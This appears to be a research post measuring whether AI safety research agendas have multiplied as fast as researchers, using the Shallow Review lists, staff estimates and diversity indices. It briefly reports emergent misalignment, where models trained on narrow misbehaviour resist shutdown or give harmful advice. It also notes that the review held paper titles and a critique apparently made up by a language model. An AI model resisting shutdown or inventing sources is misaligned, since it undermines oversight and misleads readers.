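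OpenAI had set up its Superalignment team to build an AI system that could do alignment research at roughly a human level. A commenter on the 2024 review thought the team had dissolved completely and its leaders had left. A reviewer replied that others in the community were still pursuing the agenda, and the commenter agreed. The entry stayed in the list as "automated alignment research", with 10 to 50 FTEs. That seems right for a list of agendas, though anyone counting teams would record a closure.

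Some additions really are new, most clearly emergent misalignment, the finding that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it misbehave much more widely. For example, it might start giving harmful advice or resisting shutdown without being trained to do either. The 2025 team called this a new agenda, listed 17 outputs and estimated that 10 to 50 FTEs worked on it.

Inoculation prompting is a smaller addition, with 4 outputs. In this method, researchers instruct a model to misbehave mildly during training so that it doesn't learn misbehaviour as a general habit. Another new entry covers training models to explain their own internal computations. "Hyperstition studies" covers research on whether stories about dangerous AI in training data make AI systems behave like the ones in the stories.

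Several other 2025 entries cover topics that the 2024 review had already mentioned without giving them separate entries. Unlearning, which means removing particular knowledge or abilities from a trained model, had only a cross-reference in 2024. The 2024 review also listed work on safeguards for models that anyone can download among the outputs of the Center for AI Safety. "Scientist AI", a plan for systems that make predictions but don't pursue goals, was a cross-reference under guaranteed safe AI, and its main proponent, Yoshua Bengio, was one of the people named there. The formal approach to safety had two entries in 2023, one in 2024 and one in 2025, when Scientist AI had its own entry next to it.

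Entries in the 2024 review would be hard to match with those in the 2025 review, because the team rebuilt the main structure. They warned that the 2025 taxonomy was specific to that year and would need to change again.

### Staff estimates for each agenda

Leech suggested in 2023 that staff estimates might be a reasonable guide to the size of each entry, since the index puts single researchers next to large companies. Here are the estimates for some agendas that are easy to follow from year to year:

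| Agenda | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative alignment | About 1,000 | 1,000+ | Over 500 |
| Reverse-engineering models | 80 | 100+ | 100–200 |
| Sparse autoencoders and similar methods | No entry | 10–50 | 50–100 |
| Activation engineering | 15 and 20, in two entries | 10+ | 20–100 |
| Control | 10 | 9 | 5–50 |
| How structure forms during training | 10 | 10+ | 10–50 |
| Guaranteed safe AI | 5 and 1, in two entries | 10–50 | 10–100 |
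| Weak models supervising stronger ones | No entry | 10–50 | 2–20 |
| Learning-theoretic agenda | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Brain-like AI safety | 1 | 1 | 1–5 |

The smallest agendas have the most precise figures, because it's easy to know who works on them. Two or three people, all known by name, work on the learning-theoretic agenda, Vanessa Kosoy's attempt at a mathematical theory of agents. There is no staff list for activation engineering, so the estimate for 2025 ranges from 20 to 100 people.

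Wide ranges can also hide changes in scope. In 2023 and 2024 the control entry listed only people from Redwood Research and gave 9 or 10 FTEs. The 2025 entry also lists the UK's AI Security Institute, DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, yet its range starts at 5. That lower end is probably too low, since it seems unlikely that Redwood's work on control shrank a lot.

The 2024 review gives 17 entries a range of 1 to 10 FTEs, for a total of 17 to 170, or about 94 at the midpoint. One correction suggests that the midpoint may be too high. Alex Altair, who ran a small theory group called Dovetail, told the reviewers that its range of 1 to 10 should be 2, averaged over the year, and they changed it. If all 17 entries had 2 FTEs, the total would be 34.

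Outside evaluations and iterative alignment, 50 entries in the 2025 review have FTE estimates. Adding these up to get a headcount gives between about 780 and 2,170, counting "100+" as 100. Even the lower total is well above the roughly 600 technical FTEs in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*.

Double counting is one likely reason. The reviewers probably estimated each entry separately, without checking how people divided their time between agendas. Jacob Steinhardt appears in five of the 2025 entries, as does Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at DeepMind.

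Two entries in Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety (2025), *Pragmatic interpretability* and "other interpretability", list the same ten people and the same estimate of 30 to 60 FTEs. The first entry covers work that uses simple interpretability tools on practical safety problems. If these are the same staff, adding the two entries counts them twice. The ten include Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the philosopher David Chalmers, who each wrote one of the listed pieces. So the names are partly a list of authors, and some of them do very little of the work.

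### Why one entry can be larger than the field

Iterative alignment makes up most of any staff total that includes it. In the 2023 index, it had an estimated 1,000 or so FTEs, while the 33 other entries outside the labs section that have staff estimates add up to about 355. Roughly three quarters of the combined total therefore comes from one rough guess.

The entry is so large because the reviewers define it by method, as "nudging base models by optimising their output". Suppose one engineer trains a model to refuse requests for help with weapons, and another trains it to give shorter answers. Both fit the description, because both collect examples of good and bad responses and adjust the model towards the good ones. A headcount of safety organisations would include the first engineer only if they belonged to a dedicated safety team, and would leave out the second.

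The people doing this work also haven't set out a shared plan that would show where safety ends and product development begins. In 2023 and 2024 the reviewers had to supply the assumptions behind the work themselves, and labelled them "imputed". These included that alignment is a fairly superficial property of a model, and that a model won't turn out to be deceptive without warning. Many engineers on these teams have probably never considered whether they agree with these assumptions.

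The entry is still worth including, because iterative alignment has more effect on the behaviour of the models people use than most of the other agendas combined, and a newcomer who relied on a list without it would miss the industry's main approach. Including it adds only one to a count of agendas, but it causes problems for anyone adding up the staff.

The fall from over 1,000 to over 500 in 2025 probably doesn't mean that half the people left. The two figures don't strictly conflict, since 1,000 is also over 500, and the team added that its estimate was right "in some sense". Some of the work moved to other entries. OpenAI's deliberative alignment, which teaches a model to reason about written safety rules, was listed as an output of iterative alignment in 2024 and under "model specs and constitutions" in 2025. New entries on safeguards, synthetic training data and the quality of human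 feedback have at least 170 FTEs between them, and some of those people would probably have been counted in the larger entry a year earlier.

The change of name also caused some confusion. Leech had kept the term "prosaic alignment" in 2023 because it was well established, despite preferring "blind output alignment". The 2024 team dropped it because they thought a field should have a name its members would accept. Someone who searched the later reviews for the old heading could easily conclude that the largest agenda of 2023 had been dropped.

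### Errors and corrections

Leech warned that the 2023 index probably had more than ten inaccurate claims and encouraged readers to complain. Some of their corrections changed the counts. Steven Byrnes noticed that the first version of the 2024 review had left out the agenda on brain-like AI, and the team restored it. Without it, the 2024 total would be 45. Another reader found that the accompanying spreadsheet listed the Center for AI Safety twice, under its full name and under its initials.

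The most serious known error was in the 2025 entry for AE Studio. Someone at AE Studio pointed out that the links to the three listed outputs worked, but the titles were of papers that didn't exist. The entry also had an invented critique, with a placeholder where the web address should have been. The commenter thought a language model had made them up and didn't know how many other entries had the same problem. The entry now has three real titles and no critique.

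Another reader asked how much of the review an AI had written. The team replied that they had written all of it themselves, and pointed to their account of how they had used language models. According to that account, the models did one simple task at a time, such as extracting details from web pages, sorting papers and formatting the final text, and people watched the results closely. The false titles still got through, probably because they sounded like things AE Studio might have written.

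The review appears to contain similar mistakes elsewhere. The entry on inoculation prompting lists a paper about instructing models to misbehave during training under Nevan Wichers and colleagues, but the entry on synthetic data lists the same paper under Said Boulite and colleagues. The synthetic data entry also gives a second paper a different lead author from the one named earlier in the review. These errors barely affect the number of agendas, since the work is real, but they matter more for counting researchers from the lists of names and papers.

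Repeated papers are a bigger problem for counts of output. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, an OpenAI study of what changes inside a model when it starts misbehaving, appears four times in the 2025 review, under OpenAI, character training, emergent misalignment and model diffing. The team did this on purpose, because one paper can belong to several agendas. The 800 links therefore include fewer than 800 separate pieces of work.

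In 2025 the reviewers tried to include early work that was hard to describe, but said they mostly failed and that the review mainly covers problems people can already write papers about. They also left out most of what researchers share in private documents and chat groups. These omissions affect some agendas much more than others. In 2023 the Alignment Research Center's theory group had no public outputs and got an entry because Leech knew about it. The reviewers could easily have missed a less well-known group with no public outputs.

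Errors and omissions may become harder to fix as the list gets longer. A reader of the 2024 review suggested turning it into a public document that researchers could edit, and in 2025 the team said it was considering continuous updates. Either change would help catch mistakes sooner, but public editing would also make the number of entries depend more on which researchers add their own work.

### A different list for the same year

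In 2025 a postdoctoral researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI also posted a taxonomy of technical AI safety, with 31 topics in eight groups. The author says the last group, which covers fairness, interface design, human involvement and effects on society, has less to do with safety. Without that group, the taxonomy has 27 topics, compared with the 74 entries in Leech's review.

| Subject | Topics in the researcher's taxonomy | Entries in the 2025 review |
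|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 4 | 14 |
| Evaluations and red-teaming | 2 | 12 |
| Systems of several AIs, and whose values to follow | 1 | 6 |

The review is more detailed than the shorter taxonomy, though their categories don't match exactly. The taxonomy has one topic for scalable oversight, with debate between AI systems and supervision by weaker models as examples, while the review has a separate entry for each.

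The short list has topics for privacy, model theft, and watermarks that show who made a piece of content, none of which has an entry in the review. Leech's team deliberately left out much security work. Conversely, emergent misalignment has no topic of its own in the short list, although it could fit under several.

The two lists also have different purposes. The researcher sorted possible subjects of study, so a topic could stay in the taxonomy even if nobody worked on it that year. Leech's team looked for people and recent outputs, so it could add an entry when new work appeared and remove one after a year without any. The researcher described the taxonomy as a rough attempt, probably biased towards familiar areas, and Leech's team said much the same about its own categories.

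The number of agendas for 2025 is 27 or 74, depending on who drew up the list. The larger count is 2.7 times the smaller, while Leech's count grew by a factor of 1.6 from 2024 to 2025, mostly because the team divided the same subjects more finely.

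## Whether agendas have multiplied as fast as researchers

Between 2023 and 2025, the number of research agendas grew by 26 to 51%, depending on how one counts them, while the number of technical AI safety researchers grew by roughly 39 to 69%. The ranges overlap, but agendas probably grew a little more slowly than researchers.

These figures come from the yearly agenda reviews and McAleese's headcounts, the only two series close enough in date and scope to compare. Both cover only technical work. The lists from before 2023 use too many different units to be comparable. McAleese counted people in 2022 and 2025 but not in 2023, so the comparison is based on an assumed growth rate for the years between. The range of 39 to 69% assumes growth of 18 to 30% a year, which is the growth in McAleese's counts after adjusting for organisations the 2022 count missed.

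### Comparing the two growth rates

One number can express how fast agendas grew relative to researchers:

e = ln(A₂/A₁) / ln(N₂/N₁)

A₁ and A₂ are the numbers of agendas at the start and end of the period, and N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of researchers. If e is 1, the numbers of agendas and researchers grew by the same percentage. If e is 0, the field gained researchers but had no more agendas than before. If e is 0.5, the number of agendas doubles when the number of researchers quadruples.

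For example, the full lists have 49 entries in 2023 and 74 in 2025, and ln(74/49) is 0.41. Two years of 18% growth multiply the number of researchers by 1.39, and ln(1.39) is 0.33. Dividing the first logarithm by the second gives e = 1.25.

| Rule for counting entries | 2023 | 2025 | e at 18% headcount growth | e at 30% headcount growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every entry | 49 | 74 | 1.25 | 0.79 |
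| Evaluations and iterative alignment each merged into one | 46 | 58 | 0.70 | 0.44 |

The merged count deserves more weight, because evaluations went from four entries to twelve mostly through finer division. With that count, e is between 0.44 and 0.70. But merging hides any new kinds of evaluation, so the true value of e may be somewhat higher.

The merged list has 58 entries for 2025, fewer than the 64 to 78 it would have needed to keep pace with the number of researchers. The full list has 74, which is within the 68 to 83 it would have needed. Whether agendas kept up therefore depends on how one classifies a dozen or so entries.

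The yearly values are much less stable. With every entry counted, e is between −0.4 and −0.2 from 2023 to 2024, and between 1.8 and 2.9 from 2024 to 2025. The rate at which researchers start agendas surely didn't change that much in a year. The reviewers changed their categories and doubled the time they spent on each entry, so most of the two-year result depends on one team's decisions in 2025. The measure also uses net totals, and the total fell in 2024 because ten entries were new but 13 disappeared.

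The result would be much lower if the headcount included the academics now entering the field. Safety papers at the three main machine-learning conferences rose from 101 in 2023 to 744 in 2025. If we count papers instead of researchers, e falls to between 0.1 and 0.2. That is probably too low, since some of these academics used to publish elsewhere or call their work something else. Still, agendas seem to have fallen further behind researchers when the definition of a safety researcher is wider.

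### Researchers per agenda

Dividing McAleese's 604 technical staff by the 74 entries of 2025 gives 8.2 researchers per agenda, or 8.6 with the round figure of 70 agendas on the *Methodology* page. The same calculation for 2023 gives 7.3 to 8.9, so the average agenda barely changed in size. With the merged counts, the average grew from 7.8–9.4 researchers in 2023 to 10.4 in 2025.

This ratio divides a count of one group by the number of agendas pursued by a larger group. The count of 604 leaves out company training teams and most academics, but the 74 entries include their work. For example, six entries come under iterative alignment, and another covers data attribution, which means tracing a model's behaviour to particular training examples. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* lists the funders of data attribution only as "various academic groups".

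Conversely, McAleese's total includes 21 people at AI-security organisations and 83 at organisations that mainly train or support other researchers. Few of these 104 people would appear under any agenda. Without them, the ratio is just under 7.

The reviewers' own staff estimates imply much bigger agendas. For the 62 entries outside iterative alignment that have an estimate, the low ends add up to about 1,120 FTEs, or 18 per entry, and the high ends to about 2,820, or 46 per entry. Some of this must be double counting. If every researcher worked on two agendas and the reviewers counted each researcher in full both times, the low total would represent about 560 people, close to McAleese's 604. An agenda would then have about 16 people on average, most of them part-time.

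Also, few real agendas are close to the average size of 8 or 18. A third of the 62 entries have at most 15 FTEs each and together account for about 7% of the estimated staff. The four largest (reverse-engineering models, safeguards, capability evaluations and red-teaming) account for 36% when counted at the low end of each range.

### The effective number of agendas

A raw count gives a lone theorist the same weight as a hundred engineers. The effective number of agendas corrects for this:

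E = 1 / Σp²

Here p is one agenda's share of all researchers, and the sum covers every agenda. Σp² is the chance that two researchers picked at random work on the same agenda. (The same researcher can be picked twice.) Ecologists use the same formula for species, and political scientists use it for parties in a parliament.

If a field has fifty agendas with 12 researchers each, every agenda has a 0.02 share of the researchers. The squared shares add up to 0.02, and E, which is 1 divided by that sum, is 50. If the field then gains one agenda with 1,000 researchers, that agenda has 62.5% of the 1,600 researchers, and its squared share is about 0.39. The other fifty squared shares add up to less than 0.003. The raw count of agendas rises to 51, while E falls to about 2.5.

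Nobody seems to have calculated E for AI safety, but the reviews include enough staff estimates to calculate it roughly. Each range below runs from the result using the low end of every estimate to the result using the high end. The calculation counts "100+" as 100 and leaves out entries without an estimate.

| Entries included | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All except iterative alignment | 9.5 | 6–17 | 22–35 |
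| The same, with evaluations other than red-teaming merged into one | 9.5 | 6–17 | 12–17 |
| All, with iterative alignment as one entry | 1.8 | 2–4 | 9–23 |

In the top row, the field appears to become two to four times as varied in two years, mostly because the reviewers divided evaluations into more entries. In 2023 one entry for capability evaluations had 63 FTEs, and by 2025 they had spread such work over many smaller entries. Recombining those entries gives 12 to 17 effective agendas, 29 to 74% more than in 2023. The number of researchers grew by a similar amount. The comparison is still imperfect because the 2025 team also divided interpretability more finely.

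The bottom row rises so steeply partly because the estimate for iterative alignment fell from about 1,000 FTEs to "over 500", which is counted here as 500. If the 2025 figure had stayed at 1,000, E would be between 4 and 12. That is still well above 1.8, because the reviewers' estimates for everything else at least tripled. But E depends heavily on one guess about company training teams, so it would be unwise to treat the rise as a measured change.

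The ranges in the table also assume that the reviewers' errors all go in the same direction. E without iterative alignment is about 16 if the largest agendas of 2025 are at the top of their ranges and the rest are at the bottom, but it could reach 42 if the large agendas are smaller than estimated and the small ones larger.

Small agendas hardly affect E. Eight of the theory entries in the 2025 review have staff estimates. Deleting them would lower the raw count by eight but would lower E only from 21.7 to 21.2, using the low end of each estimate. This makes E useful for finding out where people work, but much less useful for finding out how many different ideas the field is trying, because two theory agendas may have almost nothing in common, while tests for deception and tests for scheming overlap a great deal.

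#### Using outputs instead of staff

The number of papers and posts listed under each agenda is another possible measure of its size. The 2025 review lists 772 outputs across its 74 entries, counting an output again each time it appears. Five entries account for a quarter of them:

- red-teaming (57)
- sparse autoencoders and similar methods (44)
- capability evaluations (34)
- reverse-engineering models (33)
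- control (22)

E is about 42 when calculated from outputs instead of staff. This is above all the staff-based ranges for 2025 in the table, probably because the reviewers listed a few outputs for almost every agenda, however small. The six entries under iterative alignment have only 43 outputs, or 6% of the total, though more than 500 people may work on them. Company teams put much of their effort into products, so counting outputs makes the field look less concentrated than it is.

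### Whether newcomers join existing agendas

Most newcomers probably join an existing agenda, because fellowship mentors usually have one already and most of the employers MATS Research interviewed were hiring for existing ones. Gavin Leech also suggested in 2023 that mechanistic interpretability probably had enough people, though he acknowledged that it was an excellent way into the field because so many projects were ready to start.

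The staff estimates fit this. Four clearly new entries in the 2025 review have estimates:

- emergent misalignment (10–50 FTEs)
- training models to explain their own internal computations (2–20)
- Scientist AI (1–10)
- hyperstition studies (1–10)

Together they have between 14 and 90 FTEs, or 1 to 3% of the total without iterative alignment. A broader definition of "new" would add the other entries on training data, unlearning, data attribution, models' values, and safeguards for models that anyone can download. This would raise the share to only 16 to 21%, and several of those subjects are older than the reviews.

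The totals don't show directly what newcomers did. If an experienced researcher left interpretability for emergent misalignment and a newcomer replaced them, the totals would be the same as if the newcomer had gone straight into emergent misalignment. New agendas also start small, so we would expect them to have a low share of staff after a year or two even if many newcomers were founding them.

The conference papers are probably a better guide to what newcomers work on. About three quarters of the 2,328 safety papers accepted since 2019 date from 2025 and 2026, and most have no identifiable link to a safety organisation or funder. Interpretability and alignment training make up 48% of the papers. If each of the 17 topics is treated as an agenda, the effective number of agendas is about 6, so recent authors have mostly worked on a few large topics.

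Adversarial robustness was the largest topic from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023. Scheming, monitoring and dangerous-capability evaluations grew from almost nothing. The classifier used a fixed list of 17 topics, so it would have put a researcher who started an unusual new agenda into one of them. The data can therefore show crowding into popular topics, but not how many researchers started new agendas.

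Garg's collection of fellowship projects from 2026 could answer the question more directly if someone matched each project to an agenda in the previous year's review and counted the projects with no match. Repeating this two years later with the same fellows would also help, since fellows may work on their mentor's agenda during the fellowship and start their own afterward.

### Whether newcomers found new agendas

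Most newcomers can't have founded an agenda that made the list. Depending on the growth rate, the headcount rose by 170 to 247 people between 2023 and 2025, while the lists gained 12 or 25 entries. That is one extra entry for every 7 to 21 extra researchers. Even if two newcomers had founded each extra entry, they would make up only 10 to 29% of the growth in staff. (The true share of founders could be higher, because some new agendas replaced old ones.)

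The main evidence that agendas have multiplied as fast as researchers is the growth in the number of organisations, though the 2022 overview showed that a new group can form without a new agenda. McAleese's data show the field growing mostly by adding groups of about nine people, and MATS reports that a tenth of its earlier alumni founded an AI safety organisation.

The names in the reviews give some idea of who starts new agendas. Each of the four new entries above includes at least one person an earlier edition listed under other work. Owain Evans, now listed under emergent misalignment, was in the evaluations entry in 2023. Jacob Steinhardt, now listed under models explaining themselves, was under red-teaming that year. Alex Turner worked on activation engineering before moving into hyperstition studies, and *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* lists Yoshua Bengio under guaranteed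 safe AI.

Newcomers still seem to have done much of the work. Jan Betley, first author on the paper that introduced emergent misalignment, isn't in either earlier edition. So the common pattern may be that an established researcher starts an agenda with people who are new to the field, or at least new to the list. That would make "joining" and "founding" hard to separate in any dataset.

Some entries do seem to come entirely or mostly from people the earlier reviews had not listed. The entry on human inductive biases, which covers research on connections between how people and AI systems learn, has an estimated 4 FTEs and lists two names, neither of which appears in the 2023 or 2024 edition. High-Actuation Spaces, a theoretical project on understanding an AI's goals without relying on the details of its hardware, has an estimated 1 to 10 FTEs, and most of its listed names are new.

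These lists are only samples, headed "Some names", and reviewers are more likely to notice an agenda if they recognise someone working on it. Newcomers may have started other agendas that the reviewers did not list. Newcomers seem to have started some agendas on their own, but those agendas had apparently attracted few other people by 2025.

### Whether reviewers only looked harder

The reviewers' harder search lengthened their list of links and may also have lengthened their list of agendas. Some of the added agendas clearly aren't new work. The *Methodology* page lists "representation geometry" among the new sections for 2025, but that entry includes Paul Riechers and Adam Shai of Simplex, a small research group that already had an entry for similar work in the 2024 review.

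Data attribution is another example. The 2023 index listed an Anthropic paper on influence functions, which estimate how much each training example affects a model's output, but only among the company's general outputs. Two years later the subject had its own entry, with 12 outputs. Research on data attribution may well have grown, but it already existed in 2023.

A simple correction is to add a number k of overlooked agendas to the 2023 count:

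e = ln(A₂/(A₁ + k)) / ln(N₂/N₁)

If ten of the agendas on the full 2025 list already existed in 2023 but had no entry then, e falls from 0.79–1.25 to 0.43–0.68, and if 25 did, it falls to zero. The range for ten is almost the same as the range from the merged count, but the two corrections partly cover the same entries, so they shouldn't be added together.

The list can also grow without any new ideas, because an existing line of work can attract enough people to deserve its own entry. Three people working on unlearning within a larger interpretability team might not have justified one in 2023, while fifty would. The reviewers have no minimum size, so they have to judge when part of an agenda has become a separate agenda.

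More thorough searching raises headcounts too. In the comments on *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, McAleese promised to work on adding organisations that a reader had said were missing. If the next headcount includes them, the number of researchers will rise partly because of a better search, and e will look too low. The comparison works only if the searches for researchers and for agendas improve at about the same rate, and nobody has checked whether they do.

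The raw list probably grew mostly because it divided the work more finely and drew on better searches, while most of the added researchers went to subjects that already existed. The evidence for the first point is stronger, because anyone can compare the entries. The second depends on rough staff estimates and on conference topics that weren't designed to measure this.

### Topics and papers in other sciences

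Older sciences also seem to gain ideas more slowly than they gain papers. In 2015 the information scientist Staša Milojević measured the range of ideas in physics, astronomy and biomedicine by the variety of phrases in the titles of about 20 million articles. That range grew roughly linearly over the long run, while the number of papers grew exponentially.

This means e falls as a field grows. Suppose a field starts with 10 topics and gains another 10 each time its output doubles. The first doubling of output takes it from 10 to 20 topics, which gives an e of 1. The second takes it from 20 to 30, which gives 0.58, and the third from 30 to 40, which gives 0.42.

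In 2021 Johan Chu and James Evans found a possible reason in citation data covering about 90 million papers. When a field publishes very many papers each year, citations go increasingly to the papers already cited most, and it becomes harder for new ideas to get attention. Researchers with too much to read may rely on well-known work. A newcomer to AI safety with 800 links to choose from could easily do the same.

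These findings make an e below 1 more plausible for AI safety, but they don't establish its value. They are based on counts of papers, not researchers, and of title phrases, which are much smaller units than agendas. The trends in the older fields also took decades to appear, whereas the agenda reviews cover two years. AI safety is young and still far smaller than the fields in which Chu and Evans found the strongest effect, so its new topics may still be appearing almost as fast as new researchers.

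Milojević's method would be worth copying for AI safety. It compares samples of equal size from each period, so a field doesn't look more varied just because it has published more. The same small team could take 300 random papers from each year, remove the dates, and sort them all into agendas using one set of rules. A rise in the number of agendas per 300 papers then couldn't come from a longer search or a new taxonomy.
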